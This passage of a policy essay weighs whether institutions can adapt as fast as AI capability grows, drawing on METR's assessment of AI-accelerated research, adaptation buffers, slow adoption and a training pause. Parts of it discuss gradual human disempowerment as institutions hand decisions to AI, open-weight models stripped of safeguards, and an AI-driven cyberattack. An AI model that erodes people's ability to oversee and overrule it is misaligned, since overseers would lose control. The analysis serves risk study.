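| Institutions respond twice as fast | 16 |
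| People can tolerate twice the gap | 19 |
| The threat's speed takes twice as long to double | 24 |
| The response also speeds up, doubling every 8.6 months | 17 |
| The response also speeds up, doubling every 4.3 months | Never |

The gap stays bounded, at 20 units, only if the response accelerates as fast as the threat. Institutions would then have to close gaps on a timescale of a month after about 19 months, and of two days after three years. A parliament can't work that fast, although automatic software updates might.

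The evidence on the first quantity changed in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

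Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

One doubling in the speed of AI progress could also lead to very different futures. If progress settles at twice its old speed, a steady response would end up lagging twice as far behind as before, which people might be able to live with. If each gain in speed produces another, the lag has no limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of the second case leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The extrapolation is naive because a single change in speed can't show whether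 more will follow.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that governments can't rely only on controlling which AI systems exist and who has them. The cost of building a system with a given ability keeps falling, so more people can build one. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread, and sort the measures into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

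A hospital that repairs its software faster closes the gap sooner. Keeping paper records lets it tolerate a larger gap, because it can still treat patients after an attack. In the example above, doubling the tolerable gap added four months and doubling the response speed added about one, which is a reason to take backups and recovery plans seriously. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. It can't replace them, because institutions often learn from harm that has already happened, and such learning is useless against a first disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

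A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and common later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. She argues that society should use it to build defences, because permanently stopping the capability's spread would require ever more intrusive control over ordinary computing.

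Measuring the buffer doesn't require a scale for AI ability in general, because both the spread of a particular capability and the preparation of a particular defence can be measured in months.

For hacking, one estimate of the buffer is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, lag behind the best models. In 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months, and it found a shorter lag in later tests. Building Zero Energy took five months, and the planned switch to post-quantum cryptography should take less than seven. Both would fit within most of the 2025 range, but a law that takes 63 months would far exceed it.

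This supports Toner's emphasis on preparing early but makes the buffer look fragile. If models reach each level sooner and open-weight models follow more closely, defenders will have less time to prepare for each new threat. AISI cautions that the narrower lag may not hold for the recent jumps, since it is unclear whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. The buffer can also end abruptly if someone steals a model or finds a way around its safeguards.

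### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that rapid progress in the laboratory means rapid change elsewhere. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to be even slower. On this view, AI changes society at the speed of adoption, which depends on the same institutions that have to adapt.

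If this is right, the threat from AI can't grow faster than the institutional response for long. A hospital that needs five years to approve an AI system can use that time to write rules for it. METR's finding that models lag on judgment fits this view, as do the short horizons that Naam found in real work. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

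The argument is much weaker for harms that need no institution's approval. A criminal can break into a hospital's computer systems without retraining its staff or redesigning its buildings. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack on Zero Energy cost less than a night in many hotels. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, and that software makers who search their own code can fix flaws before attackers find them. But this only protects organisations that install the fixes promptly, so the slow adoption that protects society in their main argument leaves other organisations exposed.

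AI companies are another exception. They adopt their own products almost immediately, and METR's assessment suggests that this has already sped up research in at least one of them. Slow adoption elsewhere makes little difference to this. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research won't change most people's lives until its results are widely adopted, which will still be slow. The disagreement is then about how much damage is possible without wide adoption, and Zero Energy is evidence that it could be considerable in computer security.

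### When faster adaptation gives control away

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind the previous positions that a quick response is good. The easiest way for an institution to speed up is to hand more of its work to AI systems, and people could then lose the influence they were trying to protect.

Suppose a regulator has to examine ten times as many AI products as last year. It could use AI to read the applications, then to recommend decisions, and finally to make them. This would clear the backlog, and anyone measuring the gap between rules and conditions would consider it a success, but the staff might no longer understand the decisions well enough to overrule them.

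Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence in one area to spread to others. If companies no longer need workers, for example, they can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them. People usually rely on the state to correct the economy, or on public opinion to correct the state, but this fails if people are losing influence over all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI systems, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. METR's staff were doing this kind of work when they rejected every test that the models designed. The example is mildly reassuring, since the staff could still tell that the tests were useless. It would be less reassuring if the models became so good that checking their work took more time than the institution had.

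A law could require a person to approve important decisions, but this would slow the response. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the delay may be worth accepting. On this view, the goal is to protect people's ability to change course, which can decline even as measured response speed rises.

### Slowing the change

Institutions gain time whenever AI progress slows, even if they adapt no faster. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responding to Amodei, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay.

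A pause at one company would plausibly have only a small effect, because other companies would continue to train their models and Anthropic's smaller-scale research would go on. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be wrong by a large factor, but the effect would have to be far larger than estimated to give a parliament useful time.

A pause everywhere would do more. In the invented example, the gap exceeds the limit after 15 months. Stopping the threat for six weeks at the start would delay that to about 16 and a half months. If the threat's speed took twice as long to double, the gap would exceed the limit after 24 months. Slower growth gains more time because its effect accumulates, while a single pause adds only its own length.

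Amodei also announced an experiment that affects growth more directly. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If every developer did this, and each had needed 90 days to build a new model with the help of the last one, each cycle would take 104 days. In the example, that would add roughly six or seven weeks, about as much as the pause everywhere. The more progress researchers can make with older models, the smaller the real effect would be.

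The estimate of two to three days is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, but Amodei said Anthropic wanted the delay so it could improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. The company has the full six weeks for that work, no matter how little the delay slows everyone else.
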